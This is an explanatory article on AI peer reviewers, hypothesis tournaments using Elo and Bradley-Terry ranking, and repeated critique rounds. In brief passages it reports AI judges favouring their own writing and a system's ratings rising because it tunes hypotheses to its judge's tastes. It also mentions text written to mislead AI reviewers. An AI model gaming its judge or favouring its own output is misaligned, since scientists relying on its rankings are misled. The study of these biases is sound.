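Across all error types, the stage responsible for each type found 61% of the errors, so most of the gain came before the system criticised its own draft. This supports giving reviewing agents narrow tasks, as Co-Scientist does, although the stages also had tools and used more computation than the single prompt. The stage responsible for significance found 53% of those errors, but the final review included only 45%, so the system lost some valid criticisms while assembling it.

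The test counts hits but not false alarms. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, because the paper's authors have already missed the real ones.

### Whether people prefer AI reviews

At the conference, each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review received an AI review alongside its human ones. The AI reviews cost less than $1 per paper and included no score. Biswas and colleagues then collected 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and conference officials, who rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2.

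AI reviews did worse on the other three criteria, as they were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, make technical errors and offer unhelpful suggestions. Respondents knew which reviews came from the AI. They also chose whether to answer the survey, so the results may not represent everyone who took part. Only 14% of the reviewers and officials said an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

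The strongest result in favour of AI reviewers comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026). The study used 124 draft papers that academics had submitted to a Harvard service for feedback, and 134 reviews that the service paid experts well to write. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

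Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools, and once with a purpose-built prompt and about 12 web searches per review. GPT-5.5 judged the AI reviews against the human ones, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews did better than the human reviews on every measure. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

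That last finding seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose best human reviewers were more accurate than any AI. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than the models in their study, so AI reviewers may have improved. But the two studies also used different papers and methods of checking. Kim and colleagues' study is more useful for understanding how specialists judge each criticism, and King and Worthington's for understanding how more recent models perform.

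King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether an AI judge would favour AI writing. The service asked reviewers to be comprehensive and helpful, and told them not to focus on whether a paper deserved publication. This is a further limitation, because a model can easily be comprehensive. The study did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

King and Worthington describe two smaller comparisons at medical journals, one favouring human reviewers and the other favouring language models. Rajakumar and colleagues compared reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing who had written each review. The editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above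 the human ones on five of seven criteria. The results could both be right because the studies measured different things, and a review can be clear and well organised while covering fewer points.

### Removing mistaken criticisms

A human author can ignore a bad review comment, but a proposing agent may try to address every criticism. If 86% of criticisms are correct, as with GPT-5.2, and the errors are independent, a list of five criticisms contains at least one mistake about half the time. Text written to influence AI reviewers can also mislead them.

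*DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, January 2026) addresses mistaken criticisms by having an author agent defend the paper. One agent first decides which criteria suit the paper, and a separate reviewing agent looks for weaknesses under each criterion. The author agent then answers each criticism, citing passages from the paper, and argues with the reviewing agent for up to three rounds. The system drops a criticism if its combined score for validity and evidence falls below 0.4.

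For example, a reviewing agent criticized a paper on antibodies for not trying other ways of training its model. The author agent pointed to the paper's explanation of its choice and to experiments supporting it. The criticism scored 0.32, and the system dropped it. The system kept 14 of the 36 criticisms of that paper and about 40% of the criticisms across all papers.

Zou and colleagues tested the system on 100 papers for which conference officials had marked each point in the human reviews as valid or invalid. They used an F1 score, which combines the share of the system's criticisms that match a valid human criticism with the share of valid human criticisms that the system finds. Removing the author agent lowered the score from 50.2 to 45.2, a larger drop than removing any other part caused. The author agent's rebuttals therefore seem to remove bad criticisms more often than good ones.

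Many of the remaining errors were demands beyond the paper's scope, such as large extra experiments. Three PhD students examined a small sample of 50 criticisms from five systems, none of which matched anything in the human reviews. Demands of this kind accounted for 71% of DIAGPaper's failures.

The method may work less well for hypotheses. DIAGPaper counts a criticism as valid if the paper's text supports it, and does not search the literature. An author agent can defend a paper by quoting a passage that the reviewer misread, but a new hypothesis offers perhaps a paragraph to quote, so the agent defending it would have to rely on outside articles or on the model's own knowledge. If the reviewing agent runs on the same model, the two agents may agree on something false.

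### Finding a flaw and judging an idea

A laboratory deciding whether to pursue an untested idea has to consider not only its flaws but also how likely it is to be true, how much it would matter if it were, and what it would cost to test. Suppose one hypothesis has a 60% chance of being right and would be worth 1 unit of scientific value, while another has a 5% chance and would be worth 50. If they cost the same to test, the second is the better choice, because its expected value is 2.5 units and the first's is 0.6. A reviewing agent that only looks for weaknesses would probably prefer the first.

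Most of the evidence on paper review concerns finding flaws. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study rated the significance of the reviewers' criticisms, not of the research itself. AI reviewers look weaker in studies that address the value of the work. In written comments on the AAAI-26 reviews, the most common complaint was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact. The system also missed planted errors about significance more often than any other type.

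*PRISM* provides similar evidence. Human reviewers found a larger share of the critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, but the AI systems' flaw-finding scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. The human result is partly circular, because the human reviews helped the conferences decide which papers to accept. One AI system, SEA, called the work new in 83% of its statements about novelty, compared with 62% for the human reviewers.

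All of these papers already had results. On untested hypotheses, AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey. A reviewing agent may therefore be good at finding flaws in a hypothesis but poor at choosing which of ten to test first.

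## Ranking hypotheses by pairwise comparison

A system that has written 200 hypotheses has to rank them, because a laboratory may have time to test only three. It can have an AI judge compare them two at a time and choose the better one. When AI judges score each hypothesis alone, they often bunch their scores together, as they did in Bao and colleagues' survey, and if forty hypotheses score 8, the scores can't show which to test first. Comparing pairs forces the judge to choose, and the judge doesn't have to make sure that an 8 means the same for the last hypothesis as for the first.

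*From Replication to Redesign* (2025) tested pairwise comparison and individual scoring on finished papers. Language-model agents compared papers in pairs, and the combined results identified high-impact papers better than individual scores did. However, the papers selected this way had less novel topics, which would be a serious drawback in a system meant to propose new hypotheses.

Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* hypotheses, which is 300 for 25 hypotheses and 19,900 for 200. Large systems therefore compare only some pairs and calculate a ranking from the incomplete record of wins and losses.

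### Elo ratings

Co-Scientist uses the Elo system, which comes from chess. Each hypothesis has a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected result of a match. If hypothesis A has rating *R_A* and hypothesis B has rating *R_B*, the expected score for A is

*E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))*

When there are no draws, *E* is the probability that A wins. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%.

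After the match, A's new rating is

*R_A + K(S − E)*

where *S* is 1 if A won, 0 if it lost and 0.5 for a draw. *K* sets how far one result can move a rating. With a large *K*, ratings adjust quickly but also jump around by chance.

Suppose *K* = 32 and a hypothesis rated 1200 beats one rated 1300. The winner's expected score was 1/(1 + 10^0.25), or about 0.36, so it gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and the loser drops by the same amount. If the favourite had won, it would have gained only about 12 points, and its opponent would have lost 12, because that result was less surprising.

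In each comparison, one hypothesis gains the rating points that the other loses, so the average rating stays at its starting value regardless of the hypotheses' quality. Some will finish with high ratings even if all 200 are worthless.

### Co-Scientist's tournament

Every new hypothesis enters Co-Scientist's tournament with a rating of 1200. For matches between top-ranked hypotheses, the Ranking agent writes a debate of several turns before choosing a winner, as in the ALS example. It compares lower-ranked hypotheses in a single turn, which uses less computation.

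Gottweis and colleagues tested whether the debates are worth running. They gave the agent 2,000 pairs of ideas in which one idea was correct. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, a debate was no more accurate than a simple request to compare the two ideas, but with the later Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was more accurate. On another 1,800 pairs, in which both ideas already had high ratings, the debate did better with either model. This supports saving debates for the top-ranked ideas, where the choices are harder and matter more.

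The agent favours new and top-ranked hypotheses when choosing matches, and it tends to pair hypotheses that resemble each other. New hypotheses need priority because their initial ratings are uninformative. With *K* = 32, an excellent hypothesis would need 18 straight wins against opponents rated 1200 to reach 1400, so one added late in a run could finish with far too low a rating if it played only a few matches.

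Pairing similar hypotheses makes for close comparisons, but it can make ratings misleading across groups. If the members of two chess clubs play only within their own club, both clubs will average 1200, even if one consists of grandmasters and the other of beginners, and the best beginner may have the same rating as the best grandmaster. Similarly, the best of ten weak hypotheses about one mechanism could rank alongside the best of ten strong ones about another. Enough matches between the groups correct this. Gottweis and colleagues did not examine in their ablations how the choice of matches affects the final order.

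### Fitting all the results at once

*Robin* (2025) describes a system that proposes drug candidates and ranks them by a related method, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Each hypothesis *i* has a strength *pᵢ*, and the probability that it beats hypothesis *j* is

*P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)*

If one hypothesis beats another in three of four comparisons, the best estimate from those results alone is that it is three times as strong. Elo's formula for expected scores is equivalent, with a tenfold ratio of strengths corresponding to a gap of 400 points and a threefold ratio to a gap of about 191.

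Elo adjusts two ratings after each match and then discards the result, so the order of the matches affects the final ratings. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model finds the strengths that make the whole record of results most probable, so the order doesn't matter. Elo suits Co-Scientist because new hypotheses keep arriving. Robin can use the Bradley-Terry-Luce model because it can rank its hypotheses after the list is complete.

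Robin compares all possible pairs when there are 25 hypotheses or fewer. For longer lists, it picks 300 pairs at random. With 100 hypotheses, each would be in six comparisons on average. Even if all 100 were equally good, four or five would probably win all their comparisons by luck. An undefeated hypothesis also causes a technical problem, since the strength that best fits its record is infinite unless the program includes a correction.

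OpenAI's o4-mini wrote Robin's hypotheses, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged them. Experts also compared some of the candidates, and Robin's developers used the experts' choices to write the judge's prompt. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

*BioDisco* (2025) uses the same kind of model to compare whole hypothesis-generating systems. It writes the formula as

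*log odds(i beats j) = α + βᵢ − βⱼ*

where *β* is the logarithm of a strength. In models of this form, the constant *α* usually represents an advantage that has nothing to do with strength, such as playing at home or appearing first on the page. A separate version that allowed for ties gave very similar results.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Both methods assume that quality lies on a single scale, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A should usually beat C. A judge with several criteria can break this rule without making any mistake. Suppose three hypotheses rank as follows on each criterion:

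| Hypothesis | Novelty | Testability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

A judge that prefers whichever hypothesis wins on more criteria will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

If A, B and C all start at 1200 points and the three matches take place in that order, with *K* = 32, C finishes with 1200.8 points, B with 1200.7 and A with 1198.5. C comes first only because it won the last match. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model would give all three the same strength, which is more accurate but doesn't help anyone choose. A scientist who cares mainly about novelty would be better off seeing the table.

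Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has limitations, citing a paper by Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan on circular results (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), but still consider it a good proxy for relative ranking. Their ablations don't measure how often the Ranking agent's choices are circular. Circular results probably matter least when one hypothesis is better on every criterion and most when the leading hypotheses have different strengths.

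### What a rising rating means

The main evidence that Co-Scientist improves its hypotheses during a run comes from these ratings. Gottweis and colleagues took 203 research goals, mostly biomedical, that people had entered into the system by early February 2025. They divided each run into ten equal periods and calculated the highest rating of any hypothesis the system wrote in each period and the average rating of the ten best. Both figures, averaged over all the goals, rose throughout the run.

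A closer test used 15 difficult goals written by seven biomedical experts, who also supplied their best guesses at the answers. The tournament compared these guesses with hypotheses from Co-Scientist and from five models working alone: Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini-high, and DeepSeek-R1. Co-Scientist eventually had higher ratings than all of them and was still improving when the runs ended. o3-mini-high and DeepSeek-R1 were competitive while using much less time and computation. All five models are now far behind the best ones, so the result is weak evidence of how Co-Scientist would compare with a single model today.

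A rising Elo curve means that the system's own judge tended to prefer hypotheses from late in a run to those from early on. The later ones may well be better, but they may also be better suited to that judge. Gottweis and colleagues point out that Elo is not a direct target of optimisation, but the system does optimise for it indirectly, because the Evolution agent starts from the winners and the Meta-review agent gives the other agents feedback on what won and lost past debates. If the judge favours long causal chains or confident wording, both agents can lead the system to produce more of them.

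Picking the top-rated hypotheses adds to the problem. Suppose a rating is the sum of a hypothesis's true quality and the judge's bias for or against it, and that the two are unrelated and follow bell curves of equal width. A hypothesis rated 200 points above the average would then, on average, be only 100 points better in quality, and the other 100 points would come from the judge's bias. The comparison with the five models has the same weakness, because the judge that scored it had guided Co-Scientist's work throughout the run, while the other models had no such guidance.

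Gottweis and colleagues also had Co-Scientist revise the experts' best guesses. The revised guesses gained rating points over time and overtook the hypotheses that the system had produced on its own. The team calls this finding preliminary. It could mean that the experts' ideas gave the system a better starting point, but the same judge measured the gain.

### Checks on the ratings

One way to check Elo ratings is to use questions with known answers. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist the GPQA Diamond questions as if they were research goals and sorted its answers into bands of 50 Elo points. Answers in higher bands were correct more often, and the top-rated answer to each question was correct 78.4% of the time.

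That pattern could arise without any skill in judging if easy questions happened to produce higher ratings. To allow for this, the researchers measured each question's difficulty by having Gemini 2.0 answer it 32 times. They also compared answers to the same question, and the higher-ranked ones were again correct more often. So answers with higher ratings are more likely to be correct, at least on exam questions. A judge can sometimes work out the answer to an exam question, but it can't do that for an open problem that only an experiment could settle.

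The other checks used outside judges. Experts assessed the results for 11 of the 15 goals, and Gottweis and colleagues say the experts' preferences appear to agree with the Elo ratings. They base this on comparing two charts and give no correlation coefficient. Four language models also ranked the systems' outputs for all 15 goals, and each preferred Co-Scientist. Two were Gemini models, which may favour text from their own family, but the other two, OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview, preferred Co-Scientist to OpenAI's own o1.

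The OpenAI judges' preference is good evidence that Co-Scientist was not just exploiting a quirk of Gemini. But different models may all rate thorough, well-organised text highly, and a system that revises its work many times will tend to produce such text. Gottweis and colleagues say that these evaluations are too small for reliable conclusions. Both evaluations also compared Co-Scientist with other systems, not its early hypotheses with its late ones, so they don't test the rising curves directly.

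### How well AI judges predict experts' choices

A more direct test is to show models pairs of research ideas and see whether they choose as experts do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) did this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

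Before discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Much of the disagreement was real, for example over how well a technique would generalise or how to weigh importance against novelty, but in 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident.

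Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from the clearest cases. They kept pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that other experts would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. A more common method, which covers only the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full, gives 83%.

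The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the worst agreed on about 41%. A judge guessing at random on that many pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best of 19 such judges, guessing independently, would score about 60% on average, so Claude Fable 5's score could be luck.

Other results suggest that it isn't entirely luck. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more computation for reasoning, and rose by the same amount in a second version of the test. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. That would be very unlikely by chance, although the figure is less certain because some proposals appear in several pairs.

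That second version compared pairwise judging with individual scoring, in which models scored one proposal at a time from 1 to 5, to two decimal places. Fable 5's scores ranked the right proposal higher in 58% of pairs, almost the same as when it compared the two directly. Pairwise comparison may therefore help less than expected if a judge can give scores fine enough to avoid ties.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs and 60% of all 92, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. On such pairs, models paid too much attention to how well each proposal answered the question, although both they and the experts had been told not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but the finding is worrying for hypothesis tournaments,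 because all the entries in a tournament address the same research goal. Hypotheses in a system like Co-Scientist do need to fit the goal, but a judge that puts too much weight on fit could favour an obvious hypothesis over a more important one.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both are among the leading models on general agent benchmarks. A model can therefore be very good at carrying out tasks without judging proposals well.

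*TASTE* may underestimate both the experts and Fable 5. A reader on LessWrong calculated that the experts had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and objected that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. The proposals were also unusually hard for a model to tell apart. Opus 4.6 had already removed those it rated weak over several rounds of filtering, so the remaining differences were mostly ones that an AI judge had missed or given little weight. The top hypotheses in a tournament are hard to compare for the same reason, since an AI judge has already rated them all highly.

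Models do much better when they can learn from results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks in which they designed an experiment, saw the outcome and designed the next one. The benchmark measures how much computation a researcher's experiments use to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than any model in the TASTE study, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the human experts. A model can recover from a poor choice of experiment once it sees the results, but a hypothesis tournament ends before there are any.

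### Position and self-preference

The order in which a judge sees two hypotheses can also affect its choice. In TASTE, swapping the proposals changed the probability a model gave its preferred answer by up to 25 percentage points. Models that were more sensitive to order also tended to agree less with the experts, even though Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders.

This position bias could accumulate over a tournament. Suppose a judge chooses the second of two equally good hypotheses 60% of the time. If the program always lists the newer hypothesis second, new hypotheses will settle about 70 Elo points above equally good old ones. The ratings would then rise during a run even if the hypotheses never improved. Listing each pair in random order removes this advantage on average but leaves some noise in each match. Running each comparison in both orders and counting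 conflicting answers as a draw is more reliable, but it requires twice as many judgments.

Gottweis and colleagues tested for position bias in 2,000 of Co-Scientist's matches by running each in both orders. With Gemini 2.0 Flash and the simple comparison prompt, the Ranking agent clearly favoured the second hypothesis. The debate prompt almost eliminated this bias. But only top-ranked hypotheses get the longer debates, while the rest are compared in a single turn. If those single-turn comparisons use something like the simple prompt, position bias could still affect which hypotheses reach the top.

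A judge may also favour its own writing. The research group Epoch AI tests models on work its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and grades them by the standard it expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

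Using stronger models may not solve this problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that the more capable ones were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more biased.

Like AI reviewers' preference for AI-written papers, this bias matters in a tournament mainly when a scientist adds a hypothesis. It could also explain part of the gain when the system revised the experts' best guesses, since each revision replaced some of the expert's wording with the model's. A model from another company could rewrite every entry in the same style before a third model judges them. That would hide differences in wording, but the judge might still prefer the kinds of ideas that language models tend to have.

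## What repeated rounds of critique change

A tournament can only pick the best of the hypotheses that enter it, so any improvement has to come from revision.

### Inside a critique round

The reviser usually receives the research question, the previous version of the idea and the criticism. In the prompt from *EvoIdeator* (2026), a system for developing research ideas, each item of feedback contains a quoted passage, the problem with it and a suggested change. The reviser must address every item with targeted edits and keep the core of the idea unless the feedback calls for a new one. If there is no feedback, it may make only small improvements. It returns the whole idea without mentioning the feedback or the earlier version, so that a later judge can't favour the idea just because it is described as improved.

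Some systems let the proposing agent argue back. Byun and colleagues had an AI judge sort these replies into four groups. The table shows an example of each, from an invented second round of critique of the blue-light hypothesis.

| Reviewing agent's demand | Proposing agent's reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The pump may not explain all of the extra survival. | Changes "the pump explains" to "the pump contributes to" | Conceded |
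| How would the cells detect blue light? | Cites light-sensing proteins found in many bacteria | Answered |
| Name the pump and give evidence that light affects it. | Names a pump but gives no evidence | Partly addressed |
| Rule out that the light breaks down the antibiotic. | Says nothing about it | Dropped |

The dropped demand is the most important one here, and the concession did some harm by making the hypothesis harder to refute. The earlier version predicted that bacteria without the pump would survive no better in light than in the dark. If the pump only contributes, they could survive somewhat better in light and the hypothesis would still stand.

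In the real exchanges, the judge (Claude Opus 4.6) counted 332 separate demands. The proposing agent conceded 61% of them, answered 27%, partly addressed 9% and dropped 3%. The agent clearly took the criticism into account, but the judge had instructions to ignore which side was scientifically right, and a model that gives in too easily would also concede most demands.

The simplest way to end the loop is to cap the number of rounds. A loop that runs until the reviewing agent has no complaints may never end, because the agent can nearly always find something to criticise. For example, Gottweis and colleagues published a Co-Scientist proposal to treat leukaemia with KIRA6, a compound that blocks a protein involved in the cell's response to stress. The proposal lists a more diverse set of cell lines among its responses to feedback on a previous version, and its plan includes several leukaemia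 cell lines and cells from patients. The accompanying review still criticises the testing for focusing on one cell line and recommends adding others.

### How much one round changes

In an October 2026 study, Byun and colleagues measured how much criticism changes a hypothesis. They used four unexpected, proprietary biomedical findings, labelled A to D. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both proposed and criticised explanations for them.

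For each finding, the researchers took five opening hypotheses from one run and reran the rest of the process from them with no critique, with one round and with up to five rounds. They repeated each condition five times, for a total of 60 runs across all the findings. Claude Opus 4.6 compared 4,863 pairs of corresponding hypotheses from different runs to determine whether each pair described the same mechanism, without being told how many rounds either hypothesis had been through.

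The divergence *D* between two runs is the share of these pairs that describe different mechanisms. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some divergence would appear even if the number of rounds made no difference. To allow for this, Byun and colleagues subtracted the divergence between reruns with the same number of rounds:

*extra divergence = D(between depths) − D(within depths)*

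For finding A, pairs of runs without critique never differed, and pairs with one round of critique each differed 58% of the time, so the average for pairs with the same number of rounds was 29%. Pairs in which only one run had a round of critique differed about 64% of the time. The extra divergence was therefore about 35 percentage points (64 minus 29).

| Finding | Reruns that differ, no critique | Reruns that differ, one round | Reruns that differ, five rounds | Extra divergence, none to one round | Extra divergence, one to five rounds |
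|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 58% | 63% | 35.4 | −4.0 |
| B | 0% | 76% | 72% | 40.1 | 7.3 |
| C | 0% | 59% | 57% | 38.3 | 2.1 |
| D | 0% | 75% | 71% | 24.2 | −0.1 |
| Average | 0% | 67% | 66% | 34.5 | 1.3 |

The first round added 34.5 points of divergence on average, and the next four added 1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. Repeating the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 as judges gave similar results.

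When the divergence between reruns is included, a hypothesis that had gone through one round of criticism differed from its uncriticised counterpart in about 68% of pairs, and from another one-round version of the same opening hypothesis in 67%. Criticism therefore did not lead repeated runs to the same answer. A laboratory that ran this system twice on the same opening hypotheses would get a different mechanism about two times in three.

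Five rounds of critique produced about the same spread of mechanisms as one, but later rounds may change the hypotheses in ways the small figure doesn't capture. Each five-round run started from the opening hypotheses, not from the result of a one-round run, so the comparison can't show how much a single chain changes between its first round and its fifth. Later rounds may also add detail, which the judge was told to disregard.

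The most important limitation is that a change in the hypotheses is not necessarily an improvement. Nobody knows the true mechanism behind any of the four findings, and Byun and colleagues did not measure whether criticism brought the hypotheses closer to it. A round that replaced every correct mechanism with a wrong one would produce as much divergence as a round that did the opposite.

### When two hypotheses count as the same

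These figures also depend on what counts as a different mechanism. Byun and colleagues compared three rules for deciding this. The first used the AI judge with written criteria. The second used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The third measured word overlap, giving more weight to rare words.

They tested the rules on hypotheses they had edited in known ways. The table shows how often each rule classed the original and edited versions as different mechanisms.

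| Edit | AI judge | Embeddings | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same mechanism | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First causal step replaced | 83% | 8% | 0% |
| A middle step replaced | 13% | 0% | 0% |

All three rules identified a paraphrase, but only the AI judge usually detected a change in the initial cause. In the blue-light example, "light makes the cells produce more of the pump" and "warmth makes the cells produce more of the pump" could share every later step and most of their words. But they are rival explanations, and it would take an experiment to tell them apart.

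The results also depended on the judge's criteria. With no written criteria, the judge called the two mechanisms different in 38% of the pairs with a new first step. Making it assess the initial cause, the route and the outcome separately raised this to 96%. The standard criteria already listed a different initial cause as grounds for calling two mechanisms different, so the 83% partly measures how well the judge followed that definition and is not evidence that the definition is right.

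Any two of the three rules agreed on 85% to 89% of 180 pairs of hypotheses that the system had generated, so the edited pairs exaggerate how much the choice of rule matters in ordinary use. But a system that uses embeddings to remove duplicates could still discard a hypothesis with a different initial cause. Co-Scientist's published outline suggests embeddings as one way for the Proximity agent to calculate similarity.

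### Whether the changes are improvements

Most of the evidence on quality comes from AI judges, and much of it concerns papers rather than hypotheses. *HLER* (2026) describes a system that writes empirical economics papers and revises them in response to a reviewing agent. Over 12 runs, the average score given by that agent rose from 4.8 out of 10 for the first draft to 5.9 after one revision and 6.3 for the final draft. Most runs stopped improving after two or three rounds. Scores for clarity rose by 2.1 points and for the credibility of the causal analysis by 1.4, but scores for novelty rose by only 0.3. As with Co-Scientist's rising Elo ratings, the agent that gave the scores had also guided the revisions.

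Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, tested revision on 30 machine-learning papers, of which ICLR had rejected 25 and narrowly accepted five. Their revising agent could edit the text, change the code and run new experiments. It had access to its earlier versions, but the reviewing agent saw only the current one, so earlier scores could not affect its review. After five rounds, papers revised using fresh reviews had gained much more than papers whose reviser was given the same general instruction each round to review its own work.

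Stanford Reviewer, a separate AI system that gave the reviser no feedback, also scored the later versions higher. This makes it less likely that the reviser was only tailoring the papers to one reviewer. But Vats and colleagues did not have Stanford Reviewer score the self-revised papers, so the evidence that fresh reviews work better than self-revision still comes only from the scores of the reviewer that wrote those reviews.

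The revisions resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in how the research was done, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea. The agent had to keep each paper's central contribution and record as unresolved any criticism that would require changing it, so it was not free to fix weaknesses in the idea. A system that refines hypotheses does not have this restriction, and in Byun and colleagues' runs the central mechanism often changed.

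Mo, Zheng and colleagues directly tested critique on hypotheses in *AgentIdeaBench* (2026). An agent searched the literature and drafted a hypothesis, and a panel of simulated experts worked through it as a thought experiment. The panel gave separate feedback on novelty and feasibility and marked a "novel core" that edits were not allowed to weaken. The agent could then search again and revise the hypothesis. Three AI judges scored the results from 1 to 10.

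| Model | Gain from the thought experiment | Probability of a gain or loss this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.61 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.36 | 0.071 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro | 0.14 and −0.06 | More than 0.6 |

Critique seemed to help the smallest model and made little difference to the two strongest. In samples of the stronger models' reasoning, Mo and colleagues found that the models already checked novelty and mechanism unprompted. If that explains the pattern, a separate critique round will add less as models improve. But the evidence is thin. The average gain was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of designs tried, and choosing the best of three separate drafts did at least as well as critique.

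When a system can test its ideas by running code, the test results are a better measure of those ideas than a judge's score. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that its ideas' advantage over the best human methods kept growing through repeated refinement, with the largest gains in the early rounds. But the system also learned from experiments along the way, so the result does not show the effect of criticism alone.

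### Finding errors without outside help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) raised early doubts about self-criticism in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models answer questions, review their answers and answer again, with no outside information. Every model they tested did worse. Over two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

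Accuracy rose only when Huang and colleagues used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. GPT-3.5 then reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Stopping at that point kept the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, which had been the main cause of the earlier drops in accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the Self-Refine experiments, a writing task in which the feedback prompt included fuller requirements than the original prompt. When they put those requirements in the original prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. The same problem could affect a system that refines hypotheses. If only the reviewing agent's prompt includes the requirement that a hypothesis be testable, the first round of critique will look valuable, although a better first prompt might have achieved the same improvement.

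All of those models are now obsolete, and newer ones do better. In June 2026, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* When the five models' results were combined, self-correction improved results on every benchmark. For two of the benchmarks, the table shows how often self-correction corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones, as shares of all questions. The logic puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check.

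| Model | Logic puzzles: repaired | Logic puzzles: spoiled | Multiple-choice reasoning: repaired | Multiple-choice reasoning: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 32.5% | 2.1% | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 0.4% | 7.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% | 0.4% | 15.5% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3.0% | 0% | 4.0% | 2.9% |

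The models could check their puzzle answers against the rules, so they rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one. On the reasoning questions, two of the five models changed slightly more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did worse after revision in Codenames, a word game with no single right move, where it changed its clue in about 99% of turns. Stav and colleagues did not test open-ended writing, which is closer to generating hypotheses than these tasks are.

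Tao, Friedland and colleagues (July 2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*. They had people and five language models answer questions and then reconsider their answers without new information. When the task was to predict a film's rating from a review, all five models' errors grew, by 5% to 29%, while people's average error shrank by 18%. People had more room to improve because their initial errors were larger. On mathematics questions, the models barely changed and people improved by 6%. The five models dated from 2024 and early 2025, but Tao and colleagues report the same pattern with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

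They argue that rereading an answer adds no information about the right answer, so revising without outside feedback amounts to generating another answer. This argument fits the film ratings but is less apt for Stav and colleagues' puzzles, because the question already contained everything needed to find a mistake and a second look could still uncover it.

A reviewing agent can find a vague term, a missing control or a contradiction by reading a hypothesis, but rereading won't show it whether, for example, a pump really expels an antibiotic. Critique rounds should therefore be better at making a hypothesis clear and testable than at making it true, unless the agents can consult articles, data or experimental results. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that models improved both with and without outside sources, but more consistently with them.

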